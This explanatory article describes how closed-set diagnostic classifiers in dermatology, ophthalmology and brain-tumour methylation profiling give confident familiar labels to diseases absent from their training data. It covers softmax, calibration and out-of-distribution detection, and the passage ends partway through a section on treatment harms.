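# Diagnostic classifiers and diseases missing from their training data

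## Diagnosis from a fixed list of diseases

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, often an image, and returns the name of a disease. Developers train it on examples that doctors have already diagnosed, such as photographs of rashes, chest X-rays or microscope images of tissue. They usually fix the list of possible answers before training, and the program then picks from that list for every patient.

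A classifier still gives a diagnosis from its list when the patient's disease is not on it. How much that matters depends largely on treatment. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, give the example of eczema and tinea, a fungal infection that can look like eczema. Doctors often treat eczema with a steroid cream, which can make tinea worse. If a patient had tinea, a classifier that could name eczema but not tinea would point the doctor towards the wrong treatment.

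A *listed disease* is one that the developers trained the classifier to name, and an *unseen disease* is one absent from the training data. A *closed-set classifier* must assign every case to one of its listed classes, whatever the patient has.

### From image to label

This section follows the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google Health because they describe each step. Their cases came from a service through which dermatologists remotely diagnose patients for 17 clinics in two US states. Each case contains one to six photographs and 45 other items, such as the patient's age and how long the problem has lasted. One patient, for example, might have a scaly red patch on the arm.

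The software resizes each photograph to 459 by 459 pixels and passes it through a convolutional neural network, which combines neighbouring pixels into new numbers, layer after layer, using weights set during training. The resulting numbers, called *features*, summarise the image in whatever way helped to separate the training diseases, and nobody picks them by hand. The software averages the features over the patient's photographs and joins them to the 45 other items. A final layer then computes a raw score for each of the 27 classes on the list, essentially by multiplying every feature by a weight specific to that class and adding up the results. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the class with the largest share becomes the top diagnosis. The full system averages six such networks and shows up to three diagnoses, leaving out any with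 a share below 0.1. In 3,756 later cases from the same service, the top diagnosis agreed with a panel of three dermatologists 71% of the time, and one of the top three did so 93% of the time.

This sequence does not separately test whether the patient has any of the listed conditions. The 27 shares must add up to 1, so if the patient has a disease outside the list, the classifier can only assign shares to the entries on it.

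Dermatologists had sorted the diagnoses in the data into 421 conditions, and Liu and colleagues limited the list to the 26 that had at least 100 cases to train on. They grouped the other 395 into a 27th class, "Other", which made up 22% of the validation cases. "Other" is a correct answer for a patient with one of those 395 conditions, although doctors can't choose a treatment from it. The network might not assign a disease outside all 421 to "Other", because it learned that class from particular diseases. A new disease that resembles eczema may well score higher as eczema.

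Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, attribute the dominance of closed-set designs partly to the standard mathematical tools, which frame recognition as choosing the most likely class from a fixed list. The closed-set assumption also affects testing. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a public contest in which teams trained classifiers on 25,331 magnified skin images of eight diseases. The 8,238 test images also included diseases missing from the training data, for which the correct answer was a ninth option, "not trained". *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* later used this test set for a classifier with eight classes, but removed the images of unlisted diseases, a quarter of the test, and scored the remaining 6,191. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a model separates eight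 diseases, but the resulting accuracy applies only to patients whose disease is on the list.

When the contest organisers scored the algorithms on those images, the 25 best gave the "not trained" answer to only 11% of them on average, about what guessing among nine options would achieve (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*). These algorithms labelled 47% as malignant, although the images showed mostly scars and benign inflammatory conditions. The task is also hard for dermatologists, who got 26% right in a comparison where the algorithms averaged 6%.

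Some newer systems drop the fixed list of answers. *SkinFlow* (2026) describes one such system for skin diagnosis and tests it on about 200 diseases, allowing for broader or closely related diagnoses. The model no longer has to choose a listed disease, but it still has no training cases for diseases missing from its data.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A classifier's *confidence* in a diagnosis is the share that softmax gives to the top class. Readers tend to take this number for the probability that the diagnosis is right, but whether it matches that probability has to be measured. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy in a given population. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

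They found that the deep networks of the time often failed this standard, with average confidence well above accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested later image models and found some of the newest and most accurate among the best calibrated, so overconfidence is not a fixed property of neural networks. This improvement helps less with unseen diseases, because calibration depends on the patient population as well as the model. Suppose a classifier is right for 80 out of 100 patients at a confidence of 0.8. Then add 25 patients with unseen diseases who also receive 0.8. All 25 diagnoses are wrong, because the correct disease is not on the classifier's list, and accuracy at that confidence falls to 80 out of 125, or 64%, even though the classifier has not changed.

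*Abstention* means withholding a diagnosis and passing the case to a clinician or a further test. Guo and colleagues suggest handing control to a doctor when confidence is low, which works well for a case that falls between two listed diseases. But an unseen disease can produce high confidence, so a rule based on confidence alone will miss some unseen diseases. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, therefore treat the task as *out-of-distribution detection*, which means scoring how much a case differs from the training data so that the system can flag it and abstain.

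### How a disease comes to be missing

Often a disease is left out because it is too rare. Developers know about it and may have a few images, but not enough to train or test a classifier. Roy and colleagues worked with a subset of the Google Health skin data in which some conditions had a single case. They cite earlier work in which methods designed for scarce examples, such as giving rare classes more weight, did not significantly improve results on such conditions. Data from more patients would help, and for a rare disease that usually means pooling cases from many hospitals.

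Sometimes doctors had not yet defined the disease when the developers drew up the list. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, give the example of a diagnostic model that has to recognise a newly defined disease or subtype alongside its original ones. Patients had the disease before it was defined, and some of their images may be in the training data under an older name. If so, the classifier has learned to give a label that doctors now consider wrong. But developers may be able to build the new class by re-examining stored cases, without waiting for new ones. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, note that advances in genetics first add diseases to the catalogue and later remove some, when conditions that looked different turn out to share a cause.

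A disease may also be missing from the training data because it did not yet exist in people when the data were collected. No chest X-ray taken before COVID-19 emerged could show it, so a classifier trained on older images had to give COVID-19 patients some other label. Searching archives or pooling data could not fill the gap until patients began to arrive. Narayanan and colleagues point out that models then had to learn the new class while scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations varied across hospitals and over the course of the pandemic.

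Common diseases can also be missing when developers collected their data for a narrower purpose. The 2019 skin contest was about skin cancer, and its unlisted group included eczema and psoriasis, each of which accounts for more than 10% of cases in the Google Health data. This gap is the easiest to close because many cases exist, but a clinic that uses a cancer classifier on every skin complaint will soon see patients whose diseases the classifier doesn't list.

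### The long tail

Rare diseases can together make up a substantial share of cases. Roy and colleagues count 225 conditions in their 14,427 cases. The 26 common ones have at least 100 cases each. The other 199 average about 16 cases each but together account for 3,130 cases, or 22% of the total. These rarer conditions are called the *long tail* because they form a long, low stretch on a graph of conditions ordered from most to least frequent. A classifier limited to the 26 common conditions would have no correct label for any case in the long tail.

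"Rare" in that dataset means fewer than 100 cases in one service's records, a much looser standard than the medical one. Under the European definition, a rare disease affects no more than 5 people in 10,000. Using Orphanet, a reference database that lists 6,172 such diseases, Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, have a rare disease at any given time. They consider this estimate conservative because it leaves out rare cancers and rare infections and covers only about two-thirds of the diseases for which prevalence is the right measure.

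Some rare diseases are far more common than others, which affects how much a longer list can help. In the same analysis, the 149 most common rare diseases account for roughly 80% of the patients, and 390 diseases account for more than 98%. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* finds a similar pattern, with 11% of the diseases covering 98% of the patients, but it draws on the same database, so it does not independently confirm the result. Adding the next most common diseases to a classifier should therefore cover many more patients at first and very few later on. Of the diseases analysed, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million. To find 100 living patients with one of these diseases, the minimum that the Google team set for its list, a developer would have to locate every case in a population of more than 100 million. That will not happen for most of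 these diseases, so classifiers will continue to be used on patients whose diseases are not on their lists.

### Flagging a case and learning a disease

Handling an unlisted disease involves two tasks, noticing that a case fits no listed disease and teaching the model the new disease so that it can name the next case. Bendale and Boult formalize both. In their scheme, a novelty detector first decides whether an input belongs to any known class and labels it 0, for "unknown", if it does not. People then examine and label the unknowns. Once there are enough labelled examples, a learning step adds the new classes to the classifier, and detection continues with the longer list.

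Flagging a case as "unknown" does not by itself give the patient a diagnosis or point to a treatment, because the label covers every disease outside the list. A clinician still has to diagnose each flagged case. That is acceptable for a condition that appears once a year, but if a disease spread as COVID-19 did, there would soon be more flagged cases than clinicians could review. A flag also does not establish that a disease is new, since images from a new camera could trigger it too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the arrival of a new class from a change in the inputs while the classes stay the same. For a model trained on cats and dogs, a fox is a new class, but a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is only a change in the inputs.

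Learning alone is also insufficient, because a classifier that has learned a 27th disease is still a closed-set classifier and will give the next unseen disease one of its 27 known labels. Learning also takes time, because someone has to collect and confirm the cases first, and patients need protection in the meantime. For the rarest diseases, there are never enough cases to learn from, so flagging is the only option. Training on a new class can also make the classifier less accurate on the old ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

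Someone has to sort the flagged cases before a classifier can learn new diseases from them. *OpenHAIV* (2025), a software framework that combines detection and learning, notes that new data usually mix known and unknown classes, and that the number of unknown classes is itself uncertain. The flagged cases may include three new diseases, some unusual-looking eczema and some blurred photographs. Some researchers want to automate more of this work. *MEOW* (2026), which deals with outlining structures in three-dimensional scans, proposes that a system learn new classes from its own predictions while in use. Diagnosis would need strong safeguards for this, since a classifier that mistook a new disease for eczema would then train on its own mistake. Bendale and Boult assume that humans supply the labels, and there is good reason to keep doing so in medicine.

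The people responsible for a classifier work in a cycle. They estimate how much harm a familiar label does when the true disease needs different treatment, and use this to decide how many false alarms to accept. They then choose a method for flagging unfamiliar cases and test it on diseases deliberately kept out of the training data. Once the classifier is in use, they monitor what it flags. When similar cases build up, clinicians work out whether they share a disease missing from the list. If they do and there are enough cases, developers add the disease as a class and check that the model can still recognise the old ones. The updated classifier then needs validation and, where the law requires it, authorisation before it is used on patients. The flagging threshold also needs checking again, because some cases that the old version should have flagged now belong to a listed disease.

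## Why an unseen disease gets a familiar label with high confidence

A closed-set classifier has to give an unseen disease one of its listed labels, and it often does so with high confidence. It could instead spread its confidence evenly over the list, and a rule for low-confidence cases would then send the patient to a doctor. The high confidence comes partly from the softmax formula, and the rest comes from what networks learn in training and from the patients on whom developers check the confidence.

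### How softmax turns scores into confidence

Softmax starts from the raw scores z₁, z₂, … zₙ, one for each of the n listed diseases, and computes the share of disease k as

share of k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where e is about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive and magnifies the gaps between scores. A disease whose score is 1 point higher than another's gets 2.7 times the share, and a lead of 4 points gives it 55 times the share.

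Suppose a skin classifier has only three labels, eczema, psoriasis and acne, and gives a photograph of a rash raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. Eczema's share is 403.4 divided by 413.5, or 0.98.

Doubling all three scores, to 12, 4 and 2, keeps the diseases in the same order and adds no information about the patient, but it raises eczema's share to 0.9996. If the share is read as a probability, the chance of error falls from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 2,600. Training encourages larger scores. The usual training penalty for a case is the negative logarithm of the share given to the correct disease. If that disease is eczema, doubling the scores reduces the penalty from 0.025 to 0.0004. A network that already ranks the correct disease first in its training cases can therefore still reduce the penalty by making its scores larger.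 Developers often add a second penalty on large weights, which limits this growth but does not remove the incentive.

Next, suppose the patient has tinea, and a classifier with tinea on its list would have scored it 8 and left the other three scores unchanged. The exponential of 8 is about 2,981, so the total rises to about 3,394. Tinea gets 0.88 and eczema drops to 0.12. Eczema's raw score is still 6, and the original classifier gave it 0.98 only because tinea was not on the list.

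Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because the shares depend only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −4, −8 and −9 but leaves the shares unchanged. A rash that matches all three diseases badly can therefore get the same 0.98 for eczema as a rash that matches eczema well, as long as eczema's score exceeds the other two by the same amounts.

### The factor that the classifier leaves out

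Write x for everything the classifier receives about a patient, and assume for simplicity that the patient has one disease. For any listed disease k,

P(k given x) = P(k given x, disease is listed) × (1 − P(unlisted given x))

Eczema is one of the listed diseases, so by the definition of conditional probability, the chance that a patient has eczema equals the chance that the patient's disease is listed, multiplied by the chance that it is eczema given that it is listed.

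A closed-set classifier reports only the first factor, the probability of each disease given that the true disease is a listed one. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explicitly defines the network as a model of class probabilities under this condition. Every training case has a listed disease, so the second factor, the probability that the disease is listed, is always 1, and training provides no test of that condition.

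In the rash example, the classifier with three diseases gives eczema a probability of 0.976. The longer list, which includes tinea, gives tinea 0.878 and eczema 0.119, which is 0.976 × (1 − 0.878). The original 0.976 is a good estimate of the chance of eczema if the disease is one of the first three, but it is not the chance that this patient has eczema.

The second factor also varies between clinics while the classifier stays the same, which is why accuracy fell from 80% to 64% in the earlier calibration example. A fifth of the patients in that example had unseen diseases, so accuracy was 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

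Some researchers try to estimate the whole product. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) multiply the rescaled top raw score by a measure of how closely the case resembles the training cases of that class. They interpret the result as an approximate probability that the input belongs to a known class and that the chosen class is correct. But they measure resemblance using the network's features, which may not contain the necessary information.

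### Features that training discards

Training rewards a network for telling the listed diseases apart. The network's features can leave out a visual detail that doesn't help with this, even if that detail would make it obvious that the disease is not on the list.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They gave each image a flagging score based on how far its features lay from those of the training classes. The *AUROC* is the chance that a random image from an unseen class gets a higher flagging score than a random image from a listed class, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For dogs, it was 0.537. A network that only has to tell cats from vehicles can succeed with features that dogs share, and the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

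Many skin diseases could cause the same failure. A network trained to separate eczema from moles and skin cancers may need to detect only redness and scaling. Tinea is also red and scaly, so if it is missing from the training data, the network may label it eczema with high confidence. The network's features may not encode the ring-shaped border that would make a dermatologist think of tinea, and if they don't, no formula applied to them afterwards can recover it.

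Li and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. To estimate the best result any feature-based method could achieve, they trained a simple classifier on examples of both the listed and the unlisted images, an advantage a real detector doesn't have. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets. Bigger networks trained on more varied images kept more of the useful detail, but the improvement was slow. The largest network tested still had more than 5% error that Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features.

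A detail can also be preserved in the features but have little or no effect on the top score. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that many of the class weights in the final layer are close to zero. These weights are useful for listed classes because each class can ignore features that matter only to the others. When the disease is unlisted, however, they can keep evidence against the top label from lowering its score. The ring-shaped border might have a large weight for some other listed disease and almost none for eczema, so it would do little to lower the eczema score.

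Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class. Forty images that belonged to the class had an average raw score of 8.96, and forty images from unlisted categories that the network had assigned to it averaged 8.14. When they combined the raw score with a comparison of the features before and after weighting, the averages were 0.65 and 0.37, a much clearer gap. They had picked the unlisted images on which the network was most confident, so the raw scores are close partly because of that selection. But these images also matter most for safety, because a confidence threshold lets them through.

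### Doubt about the label and doubt about the list

A classifier's confidence score reflects uncertainty about which listed disease fits best, not about whether the patient's disease is listed. A rash that looks halfway between eczema and psoriasis gets low confidence even though both diseases are listed, while the patient with tinea, which is not listed, gets 0.98 for eczema.

Li and colleagues call these two kinds of doubt label uncertainty and out-of-distribution uncertainty, and they measured what happens when a detector treats one as the other. They tested 14 ImageNet networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of images from listed categories. At those thresholds, scores based on confidence or raw outputs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from unlisted categories. The scores still rejected a large minority of the unlisted images, so confidence carries some information.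 A decade earlier, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that a softmax threshold somewhat improved the rejection of unknown objects.

More training data, or a vote among several networks, won't necessarily fix the problem. Disagreement among networks is a common measure of the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. But each network can only choose among the listed diseases, and the networks tend to agree more as they see more cases of those diseases. In a simplified model with three classes, Li and colleagues found that as they added training images, the model's remaining uncertainty shrank and it got worse at detecting unlisted inputs. Ten times as many eczema photographs may improve a hospital's eczema classifier, but they probably won't help it recognize tinea.

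Li and colleagues conclude from results like these that using a classifier of listed classes to detect unlisted ones is misconceived. They are right that detection can't be guaranteed, because nothing in the training forces the network to respond differently to an unseen disease. Sometimes it does respond very differently, depending on luck and on how distinctive the disease is.

### Confidence far from the training data

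A classifier can become more confident, when it should become less so, on inputs that look nothing like its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in a large family of networks if the input is far enough from that data.

Their theorem concerns networks that use ReLU, a very common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The other steps in these networks are linear or, like taking a maximum, linear in pieces. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input, meaning the input multiplied by a set of weights, plus a constant.

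Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw scores and the gaps between them change linearly with α. As the gaps grow, softmax gives the top class a share closer and closer to 1. By the theorem, for almost every starting input x and any small positive number ε, some α gives one class a share of at least 1 − ε.

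Suppose the scores in the skin example are 6, 2 and 1 at some distant point, and the constants are small enough to ignore. At twice the distance, the scores double to 12, 4 and 2, and the confidence rises from 0.98 to 0.9996. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition.

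The result doesn't apply directly to medical photographs. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. A photograph of tinea also isn't far from photographs of eczema. The theorem is more relevant to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as a laboratory value entered in the wrong units. For images, it mainly refutes the general assumption that a network becomes less confident as inputs become more unfamiliar.

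Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from the distance between the input and stored training examples. When the input is far from all the examples, these networks give every class nearly the same probability, which would be about 0.04 each for a list of 27. Whether a classifier is highly confident far from its training data therefore depends on its design. Hein and colleagues describe achieving the same behaviour in ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

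A related idea is that unseen classes produce unusually strong features, which raise the raw scores. Some studies found stronger features for unseen classes, but others found weaker ones, and Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern.

### Calibration checks only the listed diseases

Developers can correct overconfidence after training. One standard method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on cases set aside for this purpose. Dividing by 2 turns the scores 6, 2 and 1 into 3, 1 and 0.5 and lowers eczema's share from 0.98 to 0.82.

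If all the held-out cases have listed diseases, the correction can improve only the first factor in the identity. A patient with tinea and the same raw scores also gets 0.82 for eczema, but should get 0. Dividing the scores by a fixed number does not change the order of the diseases or add information about the patient. It also does not help with the distant inputs in the theorem, because gaps between scores that grow without limit still do so after the division.

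Calibrating this way is normal practice. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed images of unlisted diseases from the 2019 contest's test set, and also used only the eight listed diseases to choose its calibration and decision thresholds.

Calibration can also fail on listed diseases when the images come from a new place. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, 2021) trained networks to tell melanoma from ordinary moles and calibrated them on validation images. They then tested one of the networks on uncurated photographs from a remote dermatology service for US veterans. Its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its observed accuracy was 77.2%. In a clinic that also sees unlisted diseases, this error adds to the error from the missing factor.

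### Why a similar disease is harder to catch than a damaged image

A photograph can be unfamiliar because it is blurred, shows the wrong part of the body, or shows a disease that isn't on the classifier's list. These are very different problems for a detector. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) measured the difference. They trained networks on retinal photographs showing 16 conditions and kept 24 others out of training. They then tried to flag several kinds of unfamiliar image. The table gives the results for their method, which had the best average of the six they compared. The last column uses a threshold at which 5% of images of listed diseases would cause a false alarm.

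| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Share that the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal diseases kept out of training | 0.60 | 91% |
| Listed diseases, with the image damaged | 0.96 | 14% |
| Ultra-wide-field photographs of the retina | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 1.00 | 0% |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0% |

The detector flagged 9% of the images of unseen diseases and 5% of the images of listed ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. A test that used only damaged images and photographs of furniture would have made it look close to perfect.

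Some design details widen the gap. Anudeep and Sundaresan damaged the images severely, for example by deleting half the pixels. They also used everyday photographs as training examples of what to reject, so perfect detection of other everyday photographs is not surprising. Some of the unseen conditions are also close relatives of listed ones. Papilledema, a swelling of the optic disc caused by raised pressure around the brain, was kept out, while optic disc edema was on the list. Confusing the two is a smaller visual error than most, though the raised pressure may need urgent attention. Even so, 0.60 is a very weak result for the best method in a 2026 comparison.

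Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis* (2022) offers an explanation. It holds that networks detect novelty mostly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Heavy blur lowers the scores because it destroys the edges and textures that listed diseases normally produce, but an unseen disease of the same tissue leaves them intact. The photograph still shows a sharp retina, including its vessels and optic disc, and perhaps bleeding of a kind that several listed diseases also cause. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) provides support for the hypothesis outside medicine. For a network trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to reject than noise because they share more features with digits.

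More elaborate measures can also fail when an unseen class overlaps with the listed ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) added small random changes to a network's weights and measured how much its output moved. On non-medical data, the size of that movement separated known from unknown classes well when they were distinct, but not when they overlapped.

An unfamiliar type of image is much easier to detect than an unseen disease, although softmax confidence can still miss it. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) tested a system on chest X-rays, which it had never been trained on. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence flagged only 65.8% of the X-rays, while a score based on the distance between features flagged all of them. Li and colleagues used the same type of distance on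 their dogs and did little better than guessing, so the success with X-rays reflects how different X-rays are more than how well the score would work on a new disease.

In the benchmark *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) sort unfamiliar medical images into "near" and "far" groups and describe the near group as harder to detect. One of their tests uses a classifier trained on brain scans to separate Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. Scans showing strokes or brain tumours are near, and scans of the heart are far. The classifier would have to label a stroke patient's scan either "Alzheimer's" or "normal". They tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images and found that rankings from everyday photographs do not carry over to medical images.

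### Evidence from skin images

The 2019 skin contest remains the largest public record of how classifiers label unlisted skin diseases. Combalia and colleagues report that the 25 best algorithms called 47.1% of the images of unlisted diseases malignant: 32.4% were labelled basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. The wrong labels followed the skin's appearance. The algorithms labelled 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory lesions as basal cell carcinoma, which Combalia and colleagues think is probably because all three are pink. They labelled normal variants, a group that included dark patches of healthy skin, as melanoma 31% of the time. These results fit the account of discarded features, in which a classifier that can separate the listed diseases by colour gives the same labels to unlisted diseases of similar colour.

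The teams knew that the test would include diseases missing from the training data, and several tried to prepare. The team that came first overall collected extra images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and trained a separate class on them. Its algorithm recognised 1.6% of the unlisted images. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why this approach can fail. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network learned to put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Similarly, a network trained on examples of warts and cysts may learn little about scars.

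The 18 dermatologists, who gave 2,460 ratings of 1,269 images, did better than the algorithms on unlisted cases. On listed diseases, the algorithms often did better. The three best algorithms identified 91% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 70% for the dermatologists. High accuracy on listed diseases therefore did not indicate good performance on unlisted ones. However, the contest's published results cover only labels, not how confident the algorithms were when they chose the wrong ones.

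Young and colleagues measured their melanoma-or-mole network's confidence on images of two conditions missing from its training data: actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage, and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths common in older people. The network was less confident on these images than on moles, as it should have been, but its confidence did not differ significantly from its confidence on real melanomas (P = 0.754 for actinic and 0.480 for seborrheic keratoses). This doesn't prove that the confidence levels were equal, but a threshold strict enough to withhold a diagnosis from most keratoses would probably also withhold it from many melanomas.

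Young and colleagues also trained versions that could decline to answer, using a method that penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer. These versions declined no more often on keratoses than on melanomas. The method trains a network to decline when the listed labels are hard to tell apart, but a keratosis that looks like a melanoma clearly fits one of them.

Both studies used networks that are now old, but the problem also appeared in a 2026 experiment by Anudeep and Sundaresan, which included the skin images from the 2019 contest and again kept some diseases out of training. Two of the existing detection methods they tested got an AUROC of 0.45 on the unseen diseases, slightly worse than guessing, because they rated those diseases as a little more familiar than the listed ones. The same two methods reached 0.83 and 0.84 on damaged images. Anudeep and Sundaresan's own method did better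 on the unseen diseases but stayed below 0.85 on all three of their medical datasets. The experiment applied modern detection methods to a fairly small network, so it does not settle how the largest current models would do, but it shows that six years of work on detection had not solved the problem on the contest images.

### Evidence from brain tumour classifiers

Pathologists increasingly use classifiers that identify brain tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between types of tissue. A laboratory chip, or array, measures the marks at hundreds of thousands of sites, and the classifier compares the pattern with those of reference tumours and some normal tissues. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the two classifiers most relevant here count 0.9 or more as a match. The identity above applies to these classifiers too, because it holds for any method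 that divides probability over a fixed list, with or without a neural network.

Cotter, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *CNS methylation classifiers may misclassify normal developing cerebellar cortex as medulloblastoma*, tested three such classifiers on normal tissue from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The samples came from autopsies of three infants and three older children, none of whom had cancer. Medulloblastoma is a malignant tumour of the cerebellum. The table shows the infants' scores for medulloblastoma from the Heidelberg classifier, and their scores for a broader family of tumours that includes it from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Bethesda classifier. Cotter and colleagues ran each infant sample on both an older and a newer version of the array.

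| Age of infant | Heidelberg, older array | Heidelberg, newer array | Bethesda, older array | Bethesda, newer array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature, 28 weeks' gestation | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 days | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 months | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On the older array, the Heidelberg classifier matched two of the three normal samples to medulloblastoma. On the newer array, both scored below 0.9. A score that moves from 0.96 to 0.76 on the same tissue cannot be a stable measure of how likely the tumour is. The Bethesda classifier's score for the tumour family passed the threshold in all six runs, but its scores for specific tumour types were all below 0.5. The third classifier, built by the team's hospital, reported no match for any infant sample.

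These samples contained normal tissue, not a rare disease, and Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers were not designed for samples without a tumour. The case still illustrates the mechanism, because immature cerebellum was missing from the reference data. The Heidelberg classifier has a class for normal cerebellum, but the original reference samples for that class came from adults. In the first months of life, the cerebellum has an outer layer of rapidly dividing cells that later disappears. The most common medulloblastoma in infants is thought to arise from the same line of cells, and a signalling pathway that is overactive in that tumour also drives the layer's normal growth. Of the patterns in the reference data, the tumour's was the closest match to the immature tissue. The samples from the two teenagers, whose cerebellum is closer to the adult references, were mostly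 classified correctly as normal tissue.

A pathologist usually examines the tissue as well, as a safeguard. That safeguard is weaker here because the outer layer can also resemble a tumour under the microscope. A pathologist who already suspected a tumour could take the classifier's score as independent confirmation, even though both errors have the same biological source. Three infants are too few to estimate how often this happens. Laboratories seldom submit normal tissue for this test, but they can do so by accident, for example by sampling the wrong block of tissue.

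*Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (Moosa, Alanany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in patients with real, non-cancerous lesions. The team ran the Heidelberg and NIH classifiers on samples from 96 children treated at one hospital in Qatar, ten of whom had brain lesions that were not tumours. The NIH classifier scored four of the ten above 0.9 for a broad category, and for three of those four the category was low-grade glioma, a type of tumour. The three lesions were a cavernous angioma (a cluster of abnormal blood vessels), a lesion from the genetic disease tuberous sclerosis, and an area of malformed brain tissue. A second look under the microscope confirmed that the classifier was wrong. Moosa and colleagues warn that accepting these results could have led to unnecessary cancer treatment.

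The Heidelberg classifier did better on the same ten lesions. It scored two above 0.9, and every result above 0.3 correctly indicated normal tissue. But in the other study it matched two normal infant samples to medulloblastoma, so neither program is safe in general. Which one fails seems to depend on the tissue and on what each program's reference data contain. The effect of the array version may also depend on the tissue, because Moosa and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in their patients, while results for the infant samples changed a great deal.

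On the 75 brain tumours in the Qatar study, the NIH classifier gave a match above 0.9 for the broad category in 92% of cases and the Heidelberg classifier in 79%. The NIH classifier also gave more confident matches for lesions that were not tumours. Both classifiers had an F1 score of 0.936 on the tumours, a measure that combines false and missed diagnoses. A hospital that compared them only on tumours would not have found the difference on other lesions, and might have seen the NIH classifier's higher rate of confident matches as an advantage.

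## Estimating the harm when the two diseases need different treatment

A wrong label does harm mainly when the missing disease and the familiar one need different treatment, as they often do. Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues (2022), in *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, ran the Heidelberg classifier on tumours from 240 Swedish children whom pathologists had already diagnosed by standard methods. In 14 cases (6%), the classifier confidently contradicted the original diagnosis, and a neuropathologist who re-examined the tissue without seeing either result agreed with the classifier. The corrections would have changed care for 5% of all the children, which is most of those 14. Here the classifier corrected pathologists, but a wrong label from a classifier could change treatment in the same way.

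Treatment for the familiar disease may injure the patient or do too little while the true disease advances. The wrong label can also lead to unnecessary invasive tests.

### A treatment that injures the patient

Pyoderma gangrenosum is a rare inflammatory disease that causes painful, fast-growing skin ulcers. The ulcers look like badly infected wounds, but infection does not cause them, and doctors treat them by suppressing the immune system, usually with steroids. Doctors usually treat a severe wound infection with antibiotics and *debridement*, in which a surgeon cuts away dead or infected tissue. Injury to the skin can trigger pyoderma gangrenosum, so debridement tends to enlarge the ulcer.

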